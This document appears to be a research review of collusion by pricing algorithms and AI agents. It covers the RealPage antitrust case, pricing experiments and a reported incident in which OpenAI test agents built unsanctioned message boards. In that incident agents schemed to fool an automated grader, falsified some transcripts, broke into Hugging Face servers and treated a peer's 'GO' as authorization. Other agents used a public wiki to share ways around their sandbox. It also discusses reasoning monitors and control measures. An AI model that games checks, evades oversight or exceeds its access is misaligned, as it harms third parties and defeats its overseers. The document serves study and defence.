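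Geographic limits make it harder to recover a local price from the training data. RealPage's three existing models are allowed to distinguish between states but not between smaller areas, and any new model trained on confidential data must not distinguish between parts of the country at all. An exception applies to a building with less than two years of its own records. If its owner has no comparable building, RealPage may use another owner's data, but only from a different metropolitan area, and it may not use the same data for competing owners in one area.

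The software must also treat increases and decreases alike. If a landlord allows recommendations up to 5% above the ceiling, it must allow them up to 5% below the floor. Landlords must be free to reject a recommendation, and RealPage may not reward them for accepting it. A monitor chosen by the government will check compliance for three years, and the government can inspect the software's code. The judgment lasts seven years, but the government can end it after four.

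Calder-Wang and Kim, in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, estimate that coordination raised rents by about $25 a month for each affected home, while the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated $70 in December 2024. Both figures depend on a model of what rents would have been under competition, which nobody observed. Software that reacts faster to demand would also raise rents in a boom, even if each landlord acted alone.

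The court cases have not resolved this. The federal settlement did not require RealPage to admit wrongdoing, WSOC-TV reported. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that a court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million for renters in a separate class action. The defendants agreed to that sum to end the litigation, so it does not measure renters' losses. Those defendants deny the allegations, and the court did not decide who was right, according to the settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. A group of states is still suing and has asked the court to reject RealPage's argument that the federal deal ends their case, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*.

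### Rules for pricing software and AI agents

Recent rules differ on whether public data are safe to use. The Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) for Willow Bridge, a landlord in the same case, would let its software use advertised rents and anything else the general public can readily find, including information sold by subscription. But the software could not combine confidential data from buildings with different owners, even when Willow Bridge manages all of them. This restriction matters for AI agents because one company may run agents for several competing clients and hold all their data, even if the clients never message each other.

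New York's law, which took effect in December 2025, is broader. It bars landlords from setting rents with software that gathers prices or lease terms from several owners, processes them and recommends a rent, whether the data is public or confidential.

California's law, in effect since January 2026, applies to all industries. It defines a common pricing algorithm as any method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence a price. The law prohibits using one as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and coercing someone to adopt the price it recommends. If two sellers had the same AI model set their prices and let it read each other's prices, the model could plausibly meet the definition. The sellers would break this law only if they also conspired or used coercion.

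Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a company is responsible for its pricing algorithm much as it is for an employee, so it can't escape liability for a price-fixing deal by showing that its AI agent made it. This rule is less helpful when two agents settle on a high price by reading each other's public prices, without making a deal, because an authority may not find any message to prohibit or confidential data to remove.

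## Experiments on collusion between AI agents, with and without messages

Pricing agents can reach high prices just by watching each other, so researchers have to run the same agents with and without a message channel to measure how much collusion the channel adds. Some recent experiments do this, but the best-known ones have no channel.

The experiments also differ in what might lead the agents to collude. In some, researchers instruct the agents to favour each other, which shows what agents can do when asked. In most market experiments, nobody mentions collusion, but the agents' goal is profit, which rewards it. Companies give deployed pricing agents the same goal. In a few experiments, neither the instructions nor the goal favours collusion, and these come closest to showing what ordinary agents would do unprompted with a communication channel.

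### Pricing programs that learn by trial and error

Later research followed the design of *Artificial intelligence, algorithmic pricing, and collusion* (Calvano et al., 2020), in which programs repeatedly set prices for competing sellers and could not send each other messages.

The programs used Q-learning, a simple method of learning from experience. Each program keeps a table with an estimated long-run value for every price it could charge in every situation. After charging a price, it updates that entry:

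new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + d × best value in the next situation)

α is the weight on the latest experience and d is the weight on the next period, as in the pricing game. Suppose α is 0.1, d is 0.95, the old value is 300, the profit is 30 and the best value in the next situation is 320. The new value is 0.9 × 300 + 0.1 × (30 + 304) = 303.4. The program usually charges the price with the highest value but sometimes tries a random one, which it does less often over time.

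In the two-seller version of this market, each unit costs 1. The competitive price, at which neither seller gains by changing its own price in a single period, is 1.47. A monopolist that owned both sellers would charge 1.92. If demand is scaled so that each seller earns 22 per period at the competitive price, each earns 34 when both charge the monopoly price, and one can earn 41 for a single period by undercutting the other. The monopoly price can therefore last if d is above about 0.39.

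*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) describes how Calvano's programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level. They responded to a price cut by lowering their own prices, and this response faded over several periods. But such programs need long and costly training, and competitors can easily exploit them. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, reports that some Q-learning results disappear when the market contains random noise.

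Newer learning methods have weakened the objection about training time without removing it. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, found that these methods can reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods, which is still almost six years for a seller that changes its price every hour. In 36% of Frick's simulations, the programs had learned punishments strong enough to make a one-period price cut unprofitable.

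A company could train its program in a simulated market first, as hedge funds often do with trading software. This would avoid years of costly experiments on real customers, but the program might not collude with its real competitors. Cahyono (2026) notes in *Sticky Collusion* that collusion between Q-learning programs is fragile when a new rival arrives, because each program has adapted to the rival it trained with.

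### Language models in the same market

Language models can set prices in a market without first being trained in it. Fish and colleagues put two agents based on GPT-4 in Calvano's market for 300 periods. Each agent saw both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits for up to 100 past periods, and could leave notes for itself. The researchers told each agent to maximise long-run profit, but did not tell it how demand worked or that its competitor was a computer.

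The experiment compared two prompts, with 21 runs each. The first prompt repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability. The second encouraged the agent to consider risky or aggressive options and included the statement that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level over the last 50 periods. The first led to substantially higher prices, some above the monopoly level, and to profits close to a monopolist's.

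*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the prices in this experiment as 30–40% above the competitive level. The monopoly price is 31% above that level, so the range fits the prices under the first prompt better than those under the second.

Fish and colleagues also tested why the agents kept prices high. They restarted runs at an early point and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices, which suggests that the agents kept prices high partly to avoid a price war. On average, agents responded to a rival's price cut by cutting their own prices. The main results held with GPT-5.2, a much newer model, and when the two sellers used different pricing agents.

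This is good evidence that a profit goal can be enough to produce high prices without a communication channel. It is less clear how often this would happen in real markets. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) reports prices ranging from near-monopoly to competitive, depending on how the agents were set up. For example, agents that saw rivals' prices and a summary of past prices ended up charging competitive prices.

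*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that collusion also weakened as the number of sellers grew. Three patient language-model agents raised prices to 36% above the competitive level, four to 11% and five to 3%. Pairing a language model with a Q-learning program pushed prices back towards the competitive level, because the Q-learning program could not interpret the language model's attempts to cooperate.

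Agents can also collude on things other than price. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models that chose how much of several goods to produce divided the market among themselves, although nobody had told them to.

It is also hard to tell whether the agents learn to collude or start with high prices. When Cahyono tried Fish's prompts with the newer GPT-6-Luna, fresh agents did not price competitively by default. Customers pay the same either way, but if high prices are a model's default, replacing a colluding agent with a fresh copy would not lower them.

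### Trading programs that hold back

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, moved the experiment to a financial market. Two Q-learning programs receive an asset's value as input, while other traders buy and sell at random. A market maker sees the total orders and sets the price. If the asset is worth more than usual, the programs profit by buying it, but their own orders push the price up.

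Collusion here means placing smaller orders. If the gap between the asset's actual and usual value is 1, and each unit ordered moves the price by 1, two competing programs each order 1/3. The price rises by 2/3, and each program earns (1 − 2/3) × 1/3 = 1/9. In a perfect cartel, each would order 1/4 and earn (1 − 1/2) × 1/4 = 1/8, which is 12.5% more. The price would then end up further from the asset's actual value.

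The programs learned to keep their orders small in two ways. The first arose when there was little random trading, so a large price move revealed that someone had placed a large order. The programs then traded aggressively for a while, which punished whoever had placed it, before returning to small orders.

When there was a lot of random trading, the price no longer revealed this, but the programs still kept their orders small because of a flaw in how they learned. If a large order loses money through bad luck, the program gives it a low value in its table, so it rarely tries the order again and doesn't discover the mistake. If a large order makes money through good luck, the program gives it a high value and repeats it until the value is corrected. Over time, this biases the programs towards small orders.

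Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling any of this collusion: "How can you have secret agreements without agreements?" The objection seems weak when the programs punish large orders, because they are reacting to each other, as in other tacit collusion. It is stronger when they only share a learning flaw. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that this may not count as collusion by Calvano's definition, though they find that it harms the market in much the same way. Neither case involves a communication channel that could be closed.

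### Sellers who can message each other

Agrawal and colleagues tested how a message channel affects collusion between agents. Their market is a double auction, in which buyers post bids, sellers post asking prices, and they trade when a bid meets an ask. Five sellers each have costs of $80 per lot of metal, and five buyers each value a lot at $100, so the competitive price is $90. All ten are AI agents whose goal is to maximize their profit over 30 rounds. The sellers all used GPT-4.1.

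The researchers ran ten sessions without messages and ten in which each seller could send one message per round to all the other sellers. Nobody suggested using the messages to collude. In further sessions with messages, the researchers added pressure from a chief executive, supervision, or both. The last column gives a rough estimate of the number of lots sold, out of a maximum of 150, calculated by dividing total profit by the profit per lot at the average price.

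| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit | Lots sold (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 | 79 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 | 43 |
| Messages and supervision | $86.24 | $365 | 58 |
| Messages and pressure | $96.26 | $378 | 23 |
| Messages, pressure and supervision | $96.16 | $450 | 28 |

With messages, sellers asked for higher prices, and those prices became more alike over time. A second AI model that read the sellers' reasoning also found more signs of coordination. But the effect on the price buyers paid is uncertain, because the difference is $2.81 and the 95% confidence intervals overlap ($86.18 to $89.69 without messages and $88.06 to $92.87 with them).

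The sellers' profit was also lower with messages, even though the messages seem to have helped them agree on a high price. This was probably because they held out for prices that buyers would not pay. If the estimates are about right, the number of trades fell by almost half. Each missed trade costs the two sides $20 between them, so the lost trades may have hurt buyers more than the higher price did.

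A price that differs from the competitive price of $90 isn't by itself evidence of collusion. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) finds that prices in double auctions between language models don't get as close to the competitive price as those in auctions between people. In Agrawal's experiment, sellers' prices were further from $90 when they couldn't exchange messages than when they could, and those prices were below $90.

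In the pressure condition, the chief executive told sellers that the company tracked the average price of their trades, and threatened to decommission any that did not maintain healthy profit margins. This raised the price by almost $6. The increase may not have required collusion, since each seller had its own reason to refuse a low bid. The researchers did not test pressure without messages, so it is unknown how much the messages contributed.

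Supervision lowered the average price by about $4, but had almost no effect on sellers under pressure. It combined a warning that sellers could lose their licences with an AI overseer that read their messages and, if it found clear collusion, limited all later messages to five characters. The experiment can't separate the effects of the warning and the restriction.

### Messages that help a group

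Messages also help AI agents avoid outcomes that are bad for all of them. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024), five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents choose their catches and then talk, and the remaining fish double, up to the limit. If each agent takes 10 tons from a full lake, 50 remain and the lake refills. If each takes 12, 40 remain and the next month starts with 80.

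The researchers removed the conversations for the four models that had best managed the lake and two similar resources. Without messages, the agents tended to overuse the resource by 22%. In most of their earlier conversations, they had agreed on limits at or below the sustainable level. Even with messages, the best model, GPT-4o, sustained the resource for the full twelve months in only 53% of runs.

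Results from other games point the same way.

| Source | What it measures | No messages | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* | Cooperation in a four-player stag hunt | 0% | 96.7% |
| *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* | Groups that survive in a Mars settlement | 71% | 81% |
| Lorè and colleagues | How often agents change their action between rounds | 63.8% | 18.9% |

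*Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) reports a pilot stag hunt in which four different models could each send a single word. Aumann's argument implies that a promise to hunt stag gives the listener no information, but these agents trusted each other's promises and kept them. Communication helped less in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025), where players spent somewhat more on the settlement's shared systems when they could talk, but rarely discussed the selfish actions that put the settlement at risk.

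Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, used the most data, with 19,200 pairs of agents playing four kinds of game for ten rounds each. Before each round, the agents in half the pairs exchanged one non-binding sentence. The messages made the agents' behavior steadier and raised their average payoff by 0.4 to 1.0 points per round, in games where an agent can score between 0 and 5 points per round.

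Part of this gain came from small models' tendency to keep switching actions. Without messages, two of the four models changed their action more than 90% of the time, even in a game where one action is always better. In the other two models, messages reduced switching by only 8 and 15 percentage points. Messages may therefore do less to stabilize the actions of stronger models.

A larger difficulty is that these experiments have no third party whom cooperation could harm. Messages led the agents to cooperate more in one of Lorè's games, the prisoner's dilemma, which has the same structure as the pricing game. If the agents were sellers and cooperating meant keeping the price high, the same result would count as collusion.

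In a similar case in Piatti's simulation, factory owners who share a river agree to produce fewer widgets. This keeps the river clean, but cartels also cut production to raise prices, and the simulation doesn't include the customers whom higher prices could harm.

### Who can read the messages

In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) varied who could read the agents' messages. In their experiment, five agents each receive 20 tokens per round and decide how many to put in a common pool. Every token in the pool returns 0.32 tokens to each agent. If all five put in everything, each ends up with 32 tokens instead of 20, but each would do better by keeping its own tokens while the others contribute.

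Without messages, agents contributed something 59% of the time. This rose to 92% with public messages, but only to 70% with private messages between two agents. With both kinds available, it was again 92%, so adding private messages to public ones did little harm here.

Seyedin and colleagues suggest that allowing only private messages can be worse than allowing none. Their example is Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose agents contributed 55.5% of the time without messages and 31.5% with private ones. But in another experiment with the same no-message set-up, Gemini contributed 96% of the time. The difference between the two no-message results is larger than the drop attributed to private messages. The advantage of public messages over private ones is more reliable because it appears in the average across six models.

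In another part of the study, agents elected a manager and could send private messages to voters. Two of the six models made private deals when the manager had no salary, and five did when the manager earned 5 tokens per round, many of them offering favours in exchange for votes. Agents had the same private messaging channel in both cases, so the salary caused the change.

In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) looked for collusion that was neither instructed nor rewarded. They gave two members of a cooperative team a private channel, in tasks such as assigning software jobs or transferring hospital patients, and compared this team with one that had only a public channel. In 11 of 19 models, the pair gained an advantage over its teammates. If the channel had no effect and gains and losses were equally likely, at least 11 models would show a gain about a third of the time. Only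 two models' messages became clearly more collusive. In one private message, an agent simply claimed a task and suggested that the pair avoid duplicating work.

When the researchers instructed the pair to maximise its own joint reward, 15 of 19 models gained an advantage, a result that would occur by chance only about once in a hundred trials. Some agents agreed to collude but did not follow through, and others had too little power to succeed. In the hospital task, instructed groups did better when they included the agent that controlled shared supplies.

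The private channel also let the pair exchange more messages than their teammates could, so the comparison can't separate the effect of secrecy from that of extra communication. Giving the pair the same number of extra public messages would be a useful control. The results are fairly strong evidence that agents can use a private channel to collude when told to, and weak evidence that they do so unprompted.

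Agents in a competitive game have more reason to use a secret channel. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026), two players in a bluffing game accepted an offer of secret communication and used it to coordinate in all 31 games. About 80% of their messages revealed their private cards. However, offering a secret channel to players who are trying to win is itself a strong hint to collude. In *Who Else Is In?* (2026), Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues found that some agents told to look for a willing partner could recognise one in ordinary public discussion.

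### Agents that check each other's work

In Cahyono's experiments, a communication channel that was too narrow led to collusion. Two agents each checked a piece of computer code and then decided whether to accept the other's work. They were allowed to accept it only after seeing the complete record of what the other did. These records ran from 2,000 to 24,000 characters, but the agents could send only 200 characters in each of two rounds, so they would have had to reject everything to follow the rule.

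Each agent earns points when its verdict matches whether the work was correct. The work usually is correct, so the reward favours accepting it. *PROVE* (2026), which uses the same prompts, reproduces the instruction to maximise reward "while complying with the current verdict policy". Nobody told the agents to break the rule, but in an earlier study of this game by Shi and colleagues, pairs accepted each other's work against the rule in 94% of runs across ten models.

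Cahyono tested three recent models, letting pairs of agents start colluding and then changing one thing at a time. After being told that the reward had stopped, pairs still accepted each other's unverified work in 56%, 100% and 97% of episodes for the three models. When there was no reward, replacing one agent with a fresh copy ended the mutual acceptance, because the newcomer followed the rule. When the reward continued, collusion often returned, even if the newcomer was a different model. Erasing both agents' memories ended the collusion in every case.

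Deployed agents that keep long records of their work could continue to follow habits produced by a badly designed reward even after an operator removes it. A penalty of 10 points for each unverified acceptance did not reliably stop the collusion either. A message that named the violation cut collusion from 83% to 19% in one model, but only from 100% to 82% in a second and from 100% to 86% in a third.

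Removing the character limit reduced collusion more than any other change except erasing the agents' memories. The researcher told the agents that they could send complete records, and planted faulty work for one of them to check. Agents that had been colluding accepted it in 0 of 45, 0 of 45 and 2 of 45 cases, almost the same as agents without the shared history. They had apparently colluded to work around a rule they could not follow, rather than out of determination to protect each other. Restricting the channel further in response to the collusion would have left them with even less evidence to judge by.

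## Investigations of AI agents that built their own message boards

In most of the experiments with messages, researchers gave the agents a channel and recorded how they used it. In August and September 2026, investigators described AI agents that built their own channels even though OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. These channels were unsanctioned, meaning that nobody intended the agents to communicate through them.

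The larger incident happened in July, during a test of hacking skills called ExploitGym. Each task names a software weakness that the agent must use to retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each in its own closed environment. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

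The three investigators work for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI. On the same day, OpenAI published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and a longer technical report. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

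### How the board grew

All the agents could download software from a shared server, and some noticed traces of other agents there. Late on 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a note asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and after six hours the totals were 76 agents and 1,953 messages. One newcomer wrote "We've found other agents!" in its reasoning.

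Within an hour of the first note, an agent had suggested a way to work out the flags without doing the tasks. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have submitted these flags and received full marks. But the agents had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed that the grader would also check how each agent had obtained its flag. They spent most of the following days trying to get past this check, although OpenAI's grader didn't include it.

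The investigators sorted about 70,000 messages by content. About 53% shared information or ideas, 27% were questions or requests, and 10% reported results. Only around 5% dealt mainly with coordination, the category closest to intent sharing.

One agent took over the notes of the agent that had started the board and began handing out work. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments. The investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work from it, directly or through others.

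The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the effort to fool the grader, but it did not improve the agents' scores. On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the internet, and early the next day it found a way to extract data from the company's servers. Other agents stopped their own work to help, and over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during this period joined, mostly in the hope of learning how the grader worked. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

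### HOLD, VETO and ownership

Hundreds of agents were working on the same files and often got in each other's way, so they developed conventions to prevent this. An agent could claim a shared file or a line of work, post HOLD to ask others to wait, or post VETO to block a proposal. In the terms used for cars, these conventions are intent sharing and negotiation.

In one case, a team of agents needed a file for one of its cheating schemes, and the file disappeared. The agent that owned the file didn't answer. A second agent had a copy but hesitated, because only the owner was supposed to replace the file. It recalled that another agent had waited in a similar emergency and then acted, so it announced a countdown to restoring the file. Nobody vetoed this, and it restored the file. When the owner returned, it thanked the second agent and posted that it would hold off making changes.

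Agents on the board treated silence as consent, whereas the lane-change protocol that Molina-Masegosa and colleagues simulated treats a car's silence as refusal. The protection on the board therefore depended on how long other agents had to object. One agent proposed a riskier step, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, and went ahead when none came.

The conventions often failed in other ways. One agent found that somebody had changed shared code despite its HOLD, shortly before the code was due to run. Another complained that a peer had ignored its requests to pause and was blocking its work on Hugging Face's servers.

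Wijk and colleagues think that the agents together achieved things that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved alone. Sharing plans reduced duplicate work and made agents less likely to overwrite each other's files, so it made the misconduct more effective. It is hard to tell by how much, because the same board also carried stolen credentials and finished tools, and nobody has run the same agents with a board but without the conventions for sharing plans.

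Agents also kept promises that game theory would treat as cheap talk. Some experiments that could reveal more about the grader required the agent running them to give up its own task. One agent promised to run such an experiment, then tried to delay it by two hours. A peer urged it to "please honor commit", arguing that the result would help hundreds of others. The agent wrote that its gut was against it but that "continuity and fairness says go", and it apparently went ahead. It already believed that its own task was probably lost, so keeping the promise meant giving up less than it might seem.

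Any agent could post under any name. On 13 July, one agent accidentally impersonated another and triggered an unwanted action. Agents then began to sign important messages digitally, as connected cars do. At least 19 agents published keys, and agents sent 429 signed messages that day. However, at least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

### Agents that refused and an agent that gave way

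Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. A few refused. OpenAI quotes one that saw others breaking into Hugging Face's servers and wrote, "clearly unethical. We won't." Another agent decided not to delete or restart the company's machines, but kept using credentials it knew it shouldn't have.

The veto could also restrain misconduct. One agent had gained access to an email account and considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but first asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system), and the first agent obeyed. The agent that objected appears to be the one that had found the Hugging Face credentials and the first way in. The agents therefore enforced some limits on each other, but not the limits that OpenAI had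 set.

A message from a peer could also remove an agent's doubts. One agent wanted to run code on Hugging Face's systems but paused after noting in its reasoning that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm". Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent continued, writing, "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!"

The agent treated "GO" as an instruction, although the sender had no more authority than the receiver. Traffic engineers would call this kind of exchange prescriptive cooperation. OpenAI chose this episode as an illustration and doesn't report how often such messages changed an agent's decision.

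No agent alerted a human. Wijk and colleagues searched all their transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered doing so. Some thought it was not their job or saw no way to do it, and some posted their concerns on the message board instead.

The agents made little effort to hide from people, however, and put much more work into deceiving the automated grader and getting past automated security checks. Their messages were in abbreviated but readable English on OpenAI's own server, where OpenAI could have read them at any time. Their coordination was collusion, because it went against OpenAI's wishes and harmed Hugging Face, but for the most part it was not covert collusion directed at human overseers.

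### The causes OpenAI names

The first cause is tasks the agents could not complete. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks (22%), yet 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved.

Part of this difference may be due to time, since agents that can't solve their task keep looking for another way when others can stop. OpenAI found that agents that used more reasoning effort were more likely to take part in the board. Cahyono's code-checking agents were in a similar position because their rule was unworkable.

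The second cause is training that rewarded probing. OpenAI trains models by reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more common when it earns a high score. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a way to get the original, copied it and received a high score. OpenAI reviewed past training and found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the runs that produced the research model.

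The third cause is habits carried over from approved teamwork. OpenAI trains some agents to divide up a task and talk to each other through a dedicated tool. In rare cases, agents without the tool found other ways to collaborate during training. This often began when one agent found a note that another had left for itself. According to OpenAI's technical report, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant during one training run, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

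OpenAI believes the approved training led to the unapproved behaviour. That seems likely, but the evidence is indirect. A stronger test would be to train a similar model without the teamwork exercises and see whether it still built message boards.

### Missed warnings from May to July

OpenAI's two accounts show that its staff had several chances to notice the problem before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
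|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a note on the shared server, asking others for a missing file |
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using a message board, and agents getting internet access they should not have |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to an ExploitGym run that is using the server as a message board. On-call staff advise that they need not stop it |
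| 4–6 July | Agents overload the server. OpenAI rebuilds it, which also erases the board |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents build a new board |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests and connect its agents to the break-in |

OpenAI says the leaders responsible for handling the July outage did not know about the board or understand its significance, although responders had identified it eight days earlier. Rebuilding the server deleted the agents' messages, but the agents still had the same reasons to send them and had a new board within two days of restarting.

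OpenAI also had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible because the new board was more than two days old by then and agents described their plans openly in their reasoning.

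OpenAI doesn't say how much the estimate depends on improvements it made to the monitors for its review, using what it had learned from this incident. It also gives no false-alarm rate, the share of honest cases that a monitor wrongly flags, so controlled tests are a better way to judge the accuracy of such monitors. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and on 27 June staff received one, found the message board and let the run continue.

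### How much outsiders could check

The investigators from METR and Redwood received the contents of the main board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' reasoning and actions. They estimate that these cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board from 7 to 13 July, so the account of what the agents did there has good independent support. Their investigation did not cover OpenAI's response or how the behaviour arose in training, so the claims about the causes, the missed warnings and the estimate about monitors rely on OpenAI's own account.

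The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the material. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. The agents made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The investigators saw no sign that the model lied to them, but could not rule it out. Greenblatt semi-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation", according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*.

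Agents had falsified some entries in about 7% of the transcripts, though every case the investigators found was a small and obvious test. OpenAI's technical report says that none of the observed attempts affected the logs that its graders or monitors use. Both statements may be true if the graders and monitors read a different copy of the records, but neither account explains the difference.

OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation and could remove confidential information from the published report. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, objected that groups such as METR depend on OpenAI for continued access (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators affected some editing decisions. They stand by their conclusions and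 say they took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

### About 18,000 posts on a German wiki

*Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Slade Byrd et al., 4 September 2026) describes about 18,000 posts by AI agents on a public German wiki that people had edited only 20 times in the past decade. The agents were working on timed tasks that usually had five questions to look up online. They had plenty of time for the first question but sometimes only about a minute for each later one, so answers that other agents had already found were useful.

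OpenAI had apparently meant these agents to read the internet but not to write on it. They made their first successful post on 24 May. On 16 June they began to message each other directly, and according to a timeline on Willison's blog, they made about 13,000 edits over the next week. Agents shared answers and ways around their restrictions. When a moderator began deleting their pages, one agent posted a backup for the others to find. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 3,700 different names, though one agent may have used several.

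Von Arx and colleagues could see only the agents' posts, not their reasoning, so much of their account is inference. They inferred that the agents came from OpenAI, partly because many of them said so in their names. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September, saying that its agents had used wiki sites as impromptu message boards, according to Satter's report for Reuters.

They also inferred, from strong circumstantial evidence, that OpenAI had discovered the activity and stopped it. Internet addresses linked to the company first visited the wiki on 21 June, and the agents stopped posting the next day, apart from a brief return in early July. Nolan reported that OpenAI did not say in its statement when it had learned of the posts. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

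A third inference, still unconfirmed, is that these agents were a separate group from those that attacked Hugging Face. These agents mostly shared answers and techniques, so their wiki is better evidence of how agents use unsanctioned channels than of what happens when agents share plans.

Volunteers then began to search for similar sites. By 10 September, they had found likely agent posts on at least 14 websites, including one for a high-school chemistry class, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Most of the sites had only a handful of posts, and the volunteers could not link most of the new ones to a company.

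All the confirmed cases come from one developer, and they were discovered because the agents caused damage or left public traces. They show that current agents can build a shared channel and use it to collude, but not how often agents do so. Even in July, most of the agents that OpenAI started never used the main board. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, the 1,200 that used it were at most 6% of the total.

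### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors on all reinforcement learning and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. When a monitor raises one of the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This makes pausing the default, whereas the run on 27 June continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it.

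OpenAI is also isolating agents more strictly, restricting their internet access and setting clearer rules about who can stop a run. It is training models to report a broken task or stop safely, which directly addresses the impossible tasks, and to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents, which directly addresses the "GO" message. OpenAI has not yet shown how well this training works on agents that find a new message board.

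Cotra told Axios that relying only on secure test environments is a "losing battle", because agents with the same motives will get better at finding weaknesses. Monitoring may also become harder. Nolan reported that in OpenAI's own tests, the written reasoning of its newer model Astra revealed substantially less about possible misconduct.

On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which introduced a voluntary system for disclosing misconduct by its models. The company also released six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki, but would not say when.

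OpenAI does not plan to stop its agents from communicating. It still trains them to work together through approved tools so they can divide up large tasks. If that training did encourage the message boards, the models will also have to learn when they are allowed to collaborate.

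## Tests of monitors that look for collusion

OpenAI believes its current monitors would have caught the Hugging Face attack early, but catching an attack doesn't show how often a monitor raises false alarms. Controlled tests can measure both missed collusion and false alarms, because the researchers know which agents they set up to collude. The monitors tested so far use four kinds of evidence: agents' messages, their reactions to reworded messages, activity inside the models, and the agents' joint behaviour.

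### How researchers score a monitor

Most monitors give each conversation a suspicion score, and the overseer picks a threshold above which a score raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more collusion but also flags more honest conversations.

Researchers often summarise a monitor's performance by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the monitor gives a randomly chosen collusive case a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three collusive conversations score 9, 6 and 3, and two honest ones score 5 and 2. The collusive conversation scores higher in five of the six possible pairs (all except 3 against 5), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

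AUROC does not depend on the alarm threshold, which makes monitors easy to compare. But an overseer who has time to check only a few alarms must set a high threshold, and a monitor with a good AUROC may catch little collusion at that threshold. Researchers therefore also report how much collusion a monitor catches at a fixed false-alarm rate, often 1%.

### Reading the messages

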